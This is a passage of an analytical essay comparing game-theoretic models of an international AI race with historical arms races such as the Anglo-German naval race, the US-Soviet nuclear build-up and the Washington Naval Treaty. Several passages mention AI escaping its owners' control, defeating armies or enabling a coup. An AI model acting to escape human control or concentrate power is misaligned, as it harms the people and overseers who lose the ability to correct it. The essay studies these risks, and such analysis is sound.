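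A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* is the enmity between them. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. With no enmity, a team doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the enmity is 0.5, and the leader is 0.2 ahead, the leader will choose a safety level of 0.4. It is then certain to win the race, but with a 60% chance of disaster. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it about a 20% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, there is a 40% chance of a rival's success, which is worth 0.5 to the runner-up. Both options are worth 0.2 on average, so the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking, but it would gain if the leader were any more careful.

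The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous as enmity between teams grows, and usually as more teams join. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ (the importance of capability relative to risk-taking) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

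Surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, because close rivals who can see each other's cut safety to stay ahead. This doesn't refute Sarah Kreps's argument for openness, which concerns governments that assume the worst, while the teams in the model never panic. But it suggests that openness could make a close race between calmer governments more dangerous.

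The model is also limited by its assumption that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Under this assumption, a team with an enmity of 1 risks nothing by gambling when it would otherwise lose.

### When catastrophe is worse than defeat

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* removes that limit. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and four quantities determine what is best for them:

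- Δ is the capability gap, meaning the front-runner's lead in computing power, research and wealth.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. It is 0 if the loser does as well as the winner and 1 if the winner takes everything.
- *C* is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be much higher than 1, since extinction may be a far greater loss than victory is a gain.
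- σ is technological uncertainty. When it is close to 0, the slightest lead decides the race.

In the model, a state that pauses creates no risk of its own, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hits both. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, while median estimates for extinction are often around 5%. These surveys asked about AI in general, and some of the danger would presumably remain if both states were careful, so the model probably makes pausing look safer than it is.

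If both states do the same thing, the front-runner's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ). Each state's expected result is then

chance of winning × [s − (1 − s)C] + chance of losing × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where *s* is its own safety level and *r* is its rival's. Safety is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

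A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose the two rivals are equal, the winner takes all, only the winner's safety matters, and a racer beats a pauser 90% of the time. State A's results are:

- Both pause: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- A races and B pauses: 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.765 − 0.135C
- A pauses and B races: 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.15C = 0.1 − 0.135C
- Both race: 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C = 0.425 − 0.15C

If B pauses, A should also pause when 0.5 is more than 0.765 − 0.135C, which requires C to be above 0.265 / 0.135, or about 2. If B races, A should pause only when 0.1 − 0.135C is more than 0.425 − 0.15C, which requires C to be above 0.325 / 0.015, or about 22.

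The thresholds are so far apart because pausing does little to reduce the risk if the rival races anyway. If B pauses, A raises the chance of catastrophe from 0 to 13.5% by racing. If B races, the chance is already 13.5%, and A raises it only to 15% by racing too. By pausing in that case, A would give up most of its chance of winning to reduce the danger by a tenth.

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | A races alone | A pauses alone | Both race | Type of game |
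|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.59 | −1.25 | −1.08 | Trust game |
| 30 | 0.50 | −3.29 | −3.95 | −4.08 | Pausing is always better |

One way to judge *C* is to ask how much risk of catastrophe a government would accept to avoid certain defeat, if the gamble would otherwise end in a safe win. A government that would accept up to a one-in-three risk has a *C* of 2, and one that would accept no more than about 4% has a *C* of 22. Hendrycks and his co-authors feared that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. A tolerance of 10% corresponds to a *C* of 9, and 30% to about 2.3. Officials in that range would be in a trust game and would pause if they were sure their rival would.

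The thresholds also depend on how much speed a side gains by racing. At a σ of 0.2, one of the values the paper uses, a racer beats an equal pauser only 68% of the time, and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. They also fall if losing is less bad. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize and the racer still wins 90% of the time, the thresholds are about 1.1 and 15.

### Unequal rivals

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes four possible "worlds". In "Preemption" both states race, in "Trust" each will pause if the other does, and in "Safe Harmony" both pause without needing reassurance. Equal rivals move through these three worlds as *C* rises. In the fourth, "Subversion", which arises only between unequal rivals, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

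Suppose the front-runner would win 90% of the time if both sides raced or both paused, and everything else is as before. If the front-runner pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 50% by racing. When *C* is 4, the laggard gets 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.6) = 0.125 by racing and only 0.1 by pausing, so it races. The front-runner still gets more by pausing (0.2, since it wins safely half the time) than by racing too (0.165).

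In this example, subversion occurs only when *C* is between about 3.5 and 4.3. Both states race when *C* is lower and pause when it is higher. At those higher values, neither needs to trust the other, because the front-runner would pause even if the laggard raced. A pause can therefore be much easier to reach when one state has a large lead than when the two are level.

This gives some support to Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument for racing. He wanted the United States to build a lead so that it could later "cash in" part of it for extra safety work. But the model starts with the lead already in place, and a country has to race to get one. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed China would not start a war in the meantime. They also doubt that Washington would use the lead for safety.

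### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from the same premises used to justify it. They accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, that governments know this, and that governments want above all to survive. They then argue that a country would have to get past three dangers to win such a race.

The first risk of racing is war, because a rival that expects to lose might attack to stop the project. It might hold off if it didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be nobody to race against. It might not find out about the project, but the data centres would be hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. It might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. If spies can steal the technology,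 the lead disappears, but security good enough to stop them gives the rival more reason to attack.

The second danger is loss of control, since an AI that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast. That leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones.

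Racing to build powerful AI could also concentrate power at home. The company, official or agency that controlled the AI would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. A country that raced to protect its democracy might lose it this way. This is a good reason for Americans to hesitate, but it would probably not deter a dictator who expected to control the AI himself.

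For these reasons, Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust game. Their example gives each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. They infer that even far from perfect ways of checking a pause could be good enough.

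The greater the danger, the less a state needs to trust its rival in order to pause. In the simplified case with equal rivals, a state with a *C* of 3 should race if it thinks its rival is more than 33% likely to race. If its *C* is 10, the threshold rises to 86%. A government that is afraid enough of losing control can therefore have good reason to pause even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

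Katzke and Futerman admit that a rational state might sometimes build superintelligence anyway. In their example, the United States believes there is a 10% chance that it will lose control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance no better than extinction, it should go ahead.

That assumption seems to favour racing, since it makes catastrophe no worse than defeat, but the choice also depends heavily on how much a government values the present situation. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. If racing alone guarantees victory but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, it is worth 0.85. A government that only wants to be secure might value a world without superintelligence at 0.95, so it would hold back if its rival did. One that wants to dominate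 might value that world at 0.5, so it would race. The trust game therefore applies only if neither government has a strong ambition to be ahead, and the White House openly aims for dominance.

The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* does not include this distinction. A state that "pauses" in the model can still win safely, so pausing amounts to racing more slowly and carefully. A true moratorium would have no winner, which would suit a country that was behind but might be harder for a front-runner to accept.

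*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, reaches a trust game step by step. Dung also co-wrote *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, so the two papers are not independent. The argument starts with a prisoner's dilemma and changes one result at a time:

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
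| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Only the order of the payoffs matters. The first change leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone still beats mutual restraint. The second change makes those two outcomes equal, and the third makes mutual restraint better. The payoffs include the dangers of racing only when both sides race. A country racing alone could also lose control of its AI, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have made a stronger case by including that danger.

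Supporters of restraint think technical work on alignment would leave most of the danger in place. Even an obedient AI could provoke a preventive war, disrupt society so quickly that its institutions collapsed, or help a small group seize power. People might also hand over decisions to AI bit by bit until they no longer controlled anything important. Racing also makes alignment harder. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, and tests that reveal a dangerous system are of little use if competition keeps developers from stopping. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need advanced models to study and could use them as assistants. Both points may be true, but a faster race would also leave researchers less time to work with those models.

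Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country makes its rival less likely to race by holding back. This contradicts the first premise in the case for racing. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. Rivals do not always return restraint, as the Soviet missile build-up after 1972 showed, but Soviet leaders had no reason to think that more missiles might escape their control.

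### Whether leaders fear catastrophe enough

These results depend on what leaders believe. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries, one of which is certain to build AGI, so they choose only how fast to go. Both are likely to speed up if the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise suggests that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, to the analysis could make cooperation possible. The main disagreement is therefore about how great the danger is, rather than how the game works.

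A forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, gives a simple way to compare danger and reward. A country that could safely leave things as they are should do so if the chance of doom is above

value of winning / (value of winning + cost of doom)

If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, racing stops being worthwhile once the risk of doom passes 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both run AI companies, have put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates a mutual pause could be in everyone's interest.

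Heads of government may see much less danger in racing. In the simplified case with equal rivals, if a leader thinks racing carries a 1% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, *C* has to be above 43 for even a mutual pause to be stable. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make them less afraid of losing control, but also of a rival gaining a decisive lead.

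*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that official concern is growing. It cites the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, and the government safety institutes that followed. But most of this evidence predates the second Trump administration, whose defence department decided in January 2026 that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. The public is more cautious. In a Pew poll in February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Xi Jinping has also mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, though it is hard to tell how much weight he gives it.

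Both leaders have to be worried for restraint to hold. Suppose the rivals are equal, but one puts *C* at 10 and the other at 1. The less worried state will race whatever its rival does. The more worried one, which would have been glad to pause, then does slightly better by racing too. Convincing only one government of the danger may therefore change nothing.

A leader's personal interests may also differ from the country's. A commenter on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out that, for a powerful individual, building superintelligence quickly could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. The post's author replies that this might influence the heads of AI companies but probably doesn't influence governments yet.

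### Weapons without a shared catastrophe

The argument for mutual restraint is much weaker for ordinary military AI. A faulty targeting system can kill the wrong people or lose a battle, but it is unlikely to destroy both countries. Setting *C* to 0 in the simplified case removes the shared catastrophe. Racing alone is then worth 0.765 and a mutual pause 0.5, even though the racer's system still fails 15% of the time. If both race, each gets 0.425, which is less than if both had paused, so the two sides face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

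Katzke and Futerman accept that controls on AI in general are unlikely to succeed, partly because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They propose an agreement on superintelligence alone and would leave any limits on drones or cyberweapons to separate treaties. The United States and China could therefore both have good reason to stop short of superintelligence while still competing as hard as ever over drones.

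Some military systems endanger both sides. *Against racing to AGI* warns that autonomous weapons could attack the networks that control nuclear forces, and that AI could shorten the time commanders have to prevent a nuclear war. A nuclear mistake could destroy both, so each has a selfish reason to keep AI away from launch decisions. But Rendall and colleagues think automated launch might still appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Such a state might accept a greater risk of accidental war to ensure its enemy could not disarm it with a first strike.

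## What drove past weapons races and what ended them

Richardson's spiral occurs only if each side reacts to the other's arms. Gray thought the Soviet Union hardly reacted to American arms, and others blame build-ups on shipyards, generals and arms firms at home. Three cases are documented well enough to test these claims: the naval race between Britain and Germany, the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the naval race among the United States, Britain and Japan, which the Washington Naval Treaty interrupted in 1922.

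### Britain and Germany at sea

In 1904 Britain had 39 battleships built or under construction and Germany had 24, according to 1914-1918-online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*. Germany was building under Alfred von Tirpitz's navy laws of 1898 and 1900. Tirpitz wanted two large warships for every three British ones, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). He thought this would be enough to deter Britain from fighting Germany, because even a victory could leave Britain too weak to face France and Russia.

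The laws stated Germany's goal in absolute terms, as a fixed number of ships. Hansard (1910), the record of debates in the British Parliament, gives the target for 1920 as 38 battleships and 20 armoured cruisers. Huntington warned that governments often state their goals in absolute terms to hide the relative advantage they want, and Tirpitz's ratio of two German ships to every three British ones fits that description. Britain came to want 1.6 ships for every German one, which was just incompatible with Tirpitz's ratio. Both countries could reach their goals only if the two ratios multiplied to 1 or less, and 1.6 times two-thirds is about 1.07.

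Britain was slow to react. Tirpitz recalled in his memoirs that the British did not believe Germany could afford a first-class fleet (*England and the German Fleet*, 1920). Until well after 1906, British planners worried more about France and Russia, so HMS *Dreadnought* was not simply a response to Germany. Admiral Sir John Fisher, who was behind the ship, broke with a British custom of letting other navies innovate first and then outbuilding them. One expert estimated that the new design forced Britain to write off 75 warships and Germany only 28. Britain led Germany by 63 to 26 in older battleships, but by 1908 it had authorised only 12 of the new type, which became known as dreadnoughts, to Germany's 9. Fisher argued that somebody would soon have built such a ship anyway. The United States had authorised two similar ones in March 1905.

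Germany adopted the new type in 1906, at three large ships a year, and in 1908 raised the rate to four a year for the next four years. Britain's Liberal government, meanwhile, tried restraint. In July 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that Britain had begun only eight large armoured ships in three years, to show that it wanted to slow the race, while Germany had begun eleven (Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*). The gap was smaller for ships funded since 1905, at 12 to 14 (Hansard, 1909). Either way, Germany had not returned the restraint and was following a building plan it had fixed by law years in advance.

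By then Britain was in a panic. The Spectator (1909) reported that McKenna had admitted in March 1909 that the government no longer knew how fast Germany was building. Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, calculated that Germany might have 13 dreadnoughts to Britain's 10 by December 1910, and possibly 17 by July 1911 (The Spectator). There were signs that German yards were collecting guns and armour early. McKenna thought this was for two ships, according to *Naval Rivalry* (1909), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The Admiralty wanted six new dreadnoughts and ministers trying to save money offered four, but the government ended up building eight. It had made the last four conditional on foreign building, and when McKenna confirmed them in July he pointed to new Italian and Austrian battleships as well as German ones.

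The fears were groundless. In March 1910 Germany had 13 such ships finished or under construction and had not yet ordered the next four (Hansard (1910)). Much of Britain's strong reaction was to estimated ships that did not exist.

Britain won the naval race because it could raise money more easily than Germany. It raised taxes in its "People's Budget" of 1909, which set off a constitutional crisis, and made clear that it would pay whatever it cost to stay ahead. Germany had far more trouble raising revenue, since its states already levied most direct taxes and its national debt had more than doubled in 13 years. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the navy, announced a rule that resembled Richardson's model of arms races. Britain would keep a 60% lead in modern battleships. It would build more if Germany added ships and build fewer if Germany cut back, so Germany would gain nothing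 by building faster.

Germany kept building dreadnoughts but stopped gaining on Britain. On 21 May 1912 its parliament approved three more, according to Mental Floss. The same day it voted for a larger army, which had a growing claim on the money because of France and Russia. Germany's dreadnought fleet peaked at 64% of the size of Britain's in 1911. In 1914 it had 26 built or under construction to Britain's 45, or 58%. The two governments never signed an agreement because neither would accept terms that left it worse off. German naval leaders had still not admitted defeat when war broke out.

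### The nuclear build-up

The American and Soviet nuclear arsenals grew at different times. These rounded estimates of warheads exclude retired ones awaiting dismantlement:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 11,700 |
| 1980 | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| 1990 | 21,400 | 33,000 |
| 2000 | 10,600 | 12,000 |
| 2010 | 5,100 | 5,200 |

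Changes in the American nuclear stockpile are hard to explain if each side was simply matching the other's numbers. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, when the Soviet one was roughly a quarter of that size, and then shrank while the Soviet one multiplied.

Jennings (1974), in *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, examined whether each side's spending, troop numbers and weapons responded to the other's. He counted a race in quantity only where arms grew by at least 5% a year for three years and the rival followed within a year plus the time it took to build the weapon. By this test, there was an intense race from 1949 to 1953 and a moderate one from 1961 to 1968. After that, most of the growth in numbers was Soviet. American spending on long-range nuclear forces had peaked at about $11 billion in 1962 and ran at $7–8 billion a year from 1965 to 1973.

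American build-ups tended to follow shocks. In 1956 exaggerated reports of Soviet aircraft production led Congress to give the Air Force an extra $900 million. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, many Americans feared a "missile gap" in which the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles and the United States few. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful, fewer than the United States. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Gray counts the missile gap among three shocks that set off a surge in American defence spending, along with the Korean War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Between shocks the United States eased off, while Soviet forces grew steadily.

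Gray rejected the idea that one major weapons programme sets off another. But he thought that a large change in one side's total defence budget would eventually affect the other's, and that engineers on each side designed weapons to defeat specific enemy systems.

Missile defence is a good test of this. In 1969–70 opponents of Safeguard, an American missile defence system, argued that it would push the Soviet Union to build more missiles to overwhelm it. Even after the 1972 treaty ruled out nationwide defences, the Soviet Union built forces well suited to overwhelming them. In Gray's view, those forces were meant to destroy American missiles in their silos. Similarly, American officials had justified putting several warheads on each missile as a way to get through Soviet defences, and the United States kept doing it after the treaty had removed most of that reason.

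These multiple warheads, which could each hit a different target, could let an attacker destroy more missiles than it fired. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything can destroy only 500 silos. If every missile carries ten, it can destroy all 1,000 by firing 200, and keep 800 in reserve. The United States deployed such missiles first, in 1970. Once the Soviet Union had copied them, the Soviet versions threatened America's land-based missiles, as editors pointed out in a 1987 reprint of Huntington's article.

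Large cuts came only when relations between the two governments changed. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap a whole class of missiles and in 1991 to reduce its long-range forces. That autumn President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Gorbachev replied with similar cuts within days. Harold Brown's remark that the Soviets built whether or not America did therefore no longer held. But the Soviet Union was close to bankruptcy and collapse by then, so its cuts are weak evidence of how a confident rival would respond.

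### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all had large battleship programmes, and the United States could have outbuilt the others if Congress had been willing to pay. In 1922 the three countries agreed with France and Italy to stop. The treaty limited total tonnage in capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. It capped each new ship at 35,000 tons and, with a few exceptions, banned new capital ships for ten years. The signatories also scrapped many ships, including some still under construction.

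The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 turned a relative contest into an agreed limit. It allowed the United States about 1.67 tons of capital ships for every Japanese ton, and Japan 0.6 tons for every American ton. The two shares were just compatible because they multiply to 1. Japan's navy had wanted 0.7, which would have pushed the product above 1 and made the two goals incompatible. Japan's government settled for less partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. American codebreakers had also read the telegrams instructing the Japanese delegates, so the American negotiators knew how far Japan would give way.

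Rivalry moved to ships the treaty restricted less. The treaty allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons but did not limit their number, so the navies began building cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons. Huntington counts this as a ten-year race between the United States and Britain, which ended when the London Treaty of 1930 limited cruisers too. Navies also finished some half-built battlecruisers as aircraft carriers, which the treaty permitted within limits. Carriers turned out to matter more than battleships in the next war.

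The Washington Naval Treaty had held for twelve years when Japan demanded parity in 1934 and gave notice that it would leave at the end of 1936. The United States wanted a fleet 1.67 times the size of Japan's, so no fleet sizes could have satisfied both. In 1937 Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. Huntington attributed the treaty's failure to the people who took control of Japan in the early 1930s and rejected the unequal ratio, rather than to the ratio itself, which earlier Japanese governments had accepted.

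### Why the statistics are inconclusive

Economists have tried to measure action and reaction directly by testing whether one country's yearly military spending helps predict a rival's, beyond what the rival's own past budgets predict. Smith reports that most reviews of this work find little evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan are a partial exception. Their spending from 1962 to 1997 fitted such a pattern better than most rivals' did, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

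This is weak evidence that rivals ignore each other. The results change with the exchange rate, the measure of arms and the years a researcher chooses. Last year's budget usually predicts this year's so well that adding the rival's spending improves the prediction little. A government may also react to what it expects its rival to do, as Britain did in 1909. A credible threat to react might not appear in the data at all. If Churchill's threat to match new German ships had persuaded Germany to order none, both countries' figures would have stayed flat.

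The statistics can also make two countries appear to be reacting to each other when they are not. If shipyards in both countries lobby well enough that each navy grows by 7% a year, the navies will grow in step even if neither government pays attention to the other's fleet. The figures would look the same if both countries were arming against a third. Richardson's own figures for Europe before 1914 have this weakness.

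Weapons races also had many domestic causes. By 1914 cutting the fleet would have meant lost jobs and profits in both Britain and Germany, and navy leagues, newspapers and political parties had made battleships a matter of national pride. 1914-1918-online describes ship launches as a kind of theatre that kept hostility alive even after Britain had won the race. The Soviet planned economy promised full employment, which gave planners a reason to keep weapons designers and factories busy. Smith quotes the peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, who thought research on the history of individual weapons had made the action-reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false".

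Particular decisions are more helpful than totals because they sometimes show how one side responds when the other changes course. When Britain slowed its building from 1906 to 1908, Germany sped up, and when the 1972 treaty removed the threat of missile defences, both sides kept the weapons meant to defeat them. These cases suggest domestic causes. But Britain's eight dreadnoughts and America's 1,000 Minuteman missiles are hard to imagine without a foreign threat, real or supposed.

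Reaction to a rival and pressure at home can also work together. Huntington observed that armed services tend to overstate an enemy's strength, and that politicians believe whichever estimate supports a policy they already favour. In 1909 the British opposition campaigned on the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". Germany's programme gave supporters of a bigger navy an argument, and their campaign made Britain's reaction larger than the Admiralty had asked for. In Richardson's terms, a strong arms lobby could raise a country's reaction coefficient.

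### Whether races in quality are safer

Huntington argued that a race in quality is less likely to end in war than a race in numbers. One reason is that each new weapon gives the rivals a fresh start, which keeps them closer to equal. In May 1861, for example, France had 15 ironclad warships built or under construction and Britain had 7, although France's wooden fleet had been much smaller than Britain's. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen weapon only ten months after the United States. His other reason is that a race in quality puts less of a burden on ordinary people. A race in numbers requires ever more money and conscripts, and governments stir up hatred to justify it. A race in quality mainly replaces one weapon with another and involves scientists more than the general public.

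The 1987 editors classified his thirteen races by type and by how they ended. Among the twelve finished races, four of the six that were purely about numbers ended in war, compared with one of the six that involved new kinds of weapon. That fits the claim, but with only twelve cases, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about one time in eight even if the type of race made no difference. The editors also counted the Anglo-German naval race as having petered out, although the two countries were at war two years later.

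Causation may also run the other way. The editors suggested that a government that expects war soon buys large numbers of the weapons it already has, while one that expects years of peace has time for long research projects. A race in quality would then be a sign that war is distant and would do nothing to prevent it.

Jennings gave the claim qualified support. He counted six revolutionary changes in long-range nuclear weapons in 28 years and found that the competition became calmer as it focused more on the quality of weapons. In polls, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the Soviet Union rose from 5% in 1954 to 34% in 1973. He conceded that Soviet leaders may have become more cautious for other reasons, such as their quarrel with China and fear of nuclear destruction.

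The *Dreadnought* only partly supports Huntington's argument. It gave Germany a fresh start, but Germany never came close to equality because Britain could afford to lead in each new type of ship. The fall in British naval spending after 1904 is also weaker evidence on cost than it looks, since it happened partly because the Liberals ordered fewer ships, and spending rose again after 1909. An improvement in quality is safer only if it does not favour whoever strikes first. Multiple warheads are the clearest counterexample to his argument, because they made a surprise attack on missile silos look more rewarding.

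### What carries over to AI

The earlier argument that poor information could drive an AI race depended on both sides overestimating each other. Governments have often overestimated their rivals, usually out of fear. Britain did so in 1909, as did the United States in 1956 and again over the missile gap, and in 1914 the French and German armies each thought the other was larger. But a wish to save money can push estimates down, as it did in the 1930s, when the British government played down reports of Germany's growing air force.

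Battleships were among the easiest weapons to count because they took years to build, in yards that foreigners could visit, yet Britain still misjudged how fast Germany could produce them. Observers can count data centres in much the same way, but the count is a weaker guide to what AI can do than a count of battleships was to a navy's strength, because a better training method can improve a model without any new building. An agreement like the Washington treaty would also need a unit for setting ratios between countries. Tonnage was a fair measure of a battleship's strength, and AI has no equally good one. If governments limited computing power, developers would probably put more effort into getting better results from the computers they were allowed, as navies did with cruisers limited to 10,000 tons.

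Huntington's claim about equality fits AI fairly well so far, since rivals have usually matched new models within months. His claim about burden fits less well, because AI rivals also compete on quantity, spending heavily on data centres.

The biggest difference between AI and past weapons races is who pays. Governments paid for battleships and missiles, which had no civil use. Germany fell behind when its government could not raise the money, and the Soviet Union made deep cuts when its economy was failing. Companies are paying for most AI, so a government short of money would not necessarily slow its development, though disappointed investors might. The powers that met in Washington in 1922 saved a great deal of money by agreeing not to build battleships, whereas a similar limit on general AI would cost its signatories income from products that millions of people already use.

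## Whether arms races lead to war

In 1914 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, said that the arms race had made war "inevitable". The peacemakers of 1919 agreed and made disarmament one of the aims of the League of Nations, according to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* The 1930s seemed to prove Grey wrong, because war came after Britain and France had been slow to match German rearmament. Researchers have since tried to settle the question by counting cases.

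### How Huntington's thirteen races ended

The Federation of American Scientists editors who classified Huntington's thirteen races in 1987 also compared how long the races had lasted. They relied on the judgements of Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University "and others". By their tally, five races ended in war after about 5 years on average, three ended through arms control after about 10, and five petered out after about 20, though their list shows only four that petered out.

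The tally fits Huntington's view that a race is most dangerous near the start. A state that sees a rival catching up may attack while it is still ahead. He thought this was partly why Japan attacked the United States in 1941, since a new American shipbuilding programme would have ended Japan's naval superiority in the western Pacific. A state may also ignore its rival's build-up for years and then rush to catch up, as Britain and France did in the 1930s. The rival then has a reason to fight before it loses the advantage it has gained. If the two avoid war at these points, each becomes used to the other's yearly increases.

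This list is too short to prove much. The five races that ended in war led to only two wars, and Germany took part in four of those races. The lengths also depend on how the races are divided. The list has France and Germany racing on land from 1874 to 1894 and again from 1911 to 1914. If these were counted as one race, it would have lasted forty years and ended in war. States already close to war when they start arming will also have short races, because the war cuts them off.

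In Fearon's model, races between unequal rivals may become more dangerous as they go on. If one state can build faster than the other, both may build steadily at first, with no risk of war. Later, the slower state may gamble on skipping a round of building to save money, and the faster one may gamble on building in that round and attacking. In other versions of the model, two states fight at the outset because building up to a safe level would cost them more than an immediate war.

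If the AI race began with China's 2017 plan, it has already lasted longer than any race on Huntington's list that ended in war. But Huntington also thought that war becomes more likely just before one side overtakes the other. In AI, a new model can change the order within months, so that moment could come repeatedly.

### Counting disputes

Most later researchers counted disputes between states, in which one threatens or uses force against another, and asked whether those that followed an arms race became wars more often. In 1979, Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre used, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He multiplied the two sides' rates of military growth to get an index that was meant to be high only when both were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

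Critics soon found problems. Multiplying growth rates can make a one-sided build-up look like a race, since 18% on one side and 2% on the other give the same product as 6% on both. Wallace also split the world wars into pairs of countries, so a war of two allies against three enemies could count as six wars. He included the Soviet Union's war with Japan in 1945, which began when the Second World War was nearly over.

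In 1983 Paul Diehl tried to replicate Wallace's result with his own index and a corrected list of disputes from 1816 to 1970, and most of the link between arms races and war disappeared. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) then tested several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes. The link was positive and statistically significant in every test, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. The table gives Wallace's result and one typical result each from Diehl and Sample.

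| | Disputes after an arms race | Share that became wars | Other disputes | Share that became wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 28 | 82% | 71 | 4% |
| Diehl, 1983 | 13 | 23% | 73 | 12% |
| Sample, 1997 | 53 | 26% | 204 | 8% |

If races made no difference, a gap as large as Diehl's would turn up by chance about three times in ten, and one as large as Sample's about three times in ten thousand. Sample's figures are the best of the three, and they are much less alarming than Wallace's. In Sample's data, disputes that followed a race were about three times as likely to become wars as other disputes, but nearly three-quarters of them did not, and 17 of the 31 wars had no race before them.

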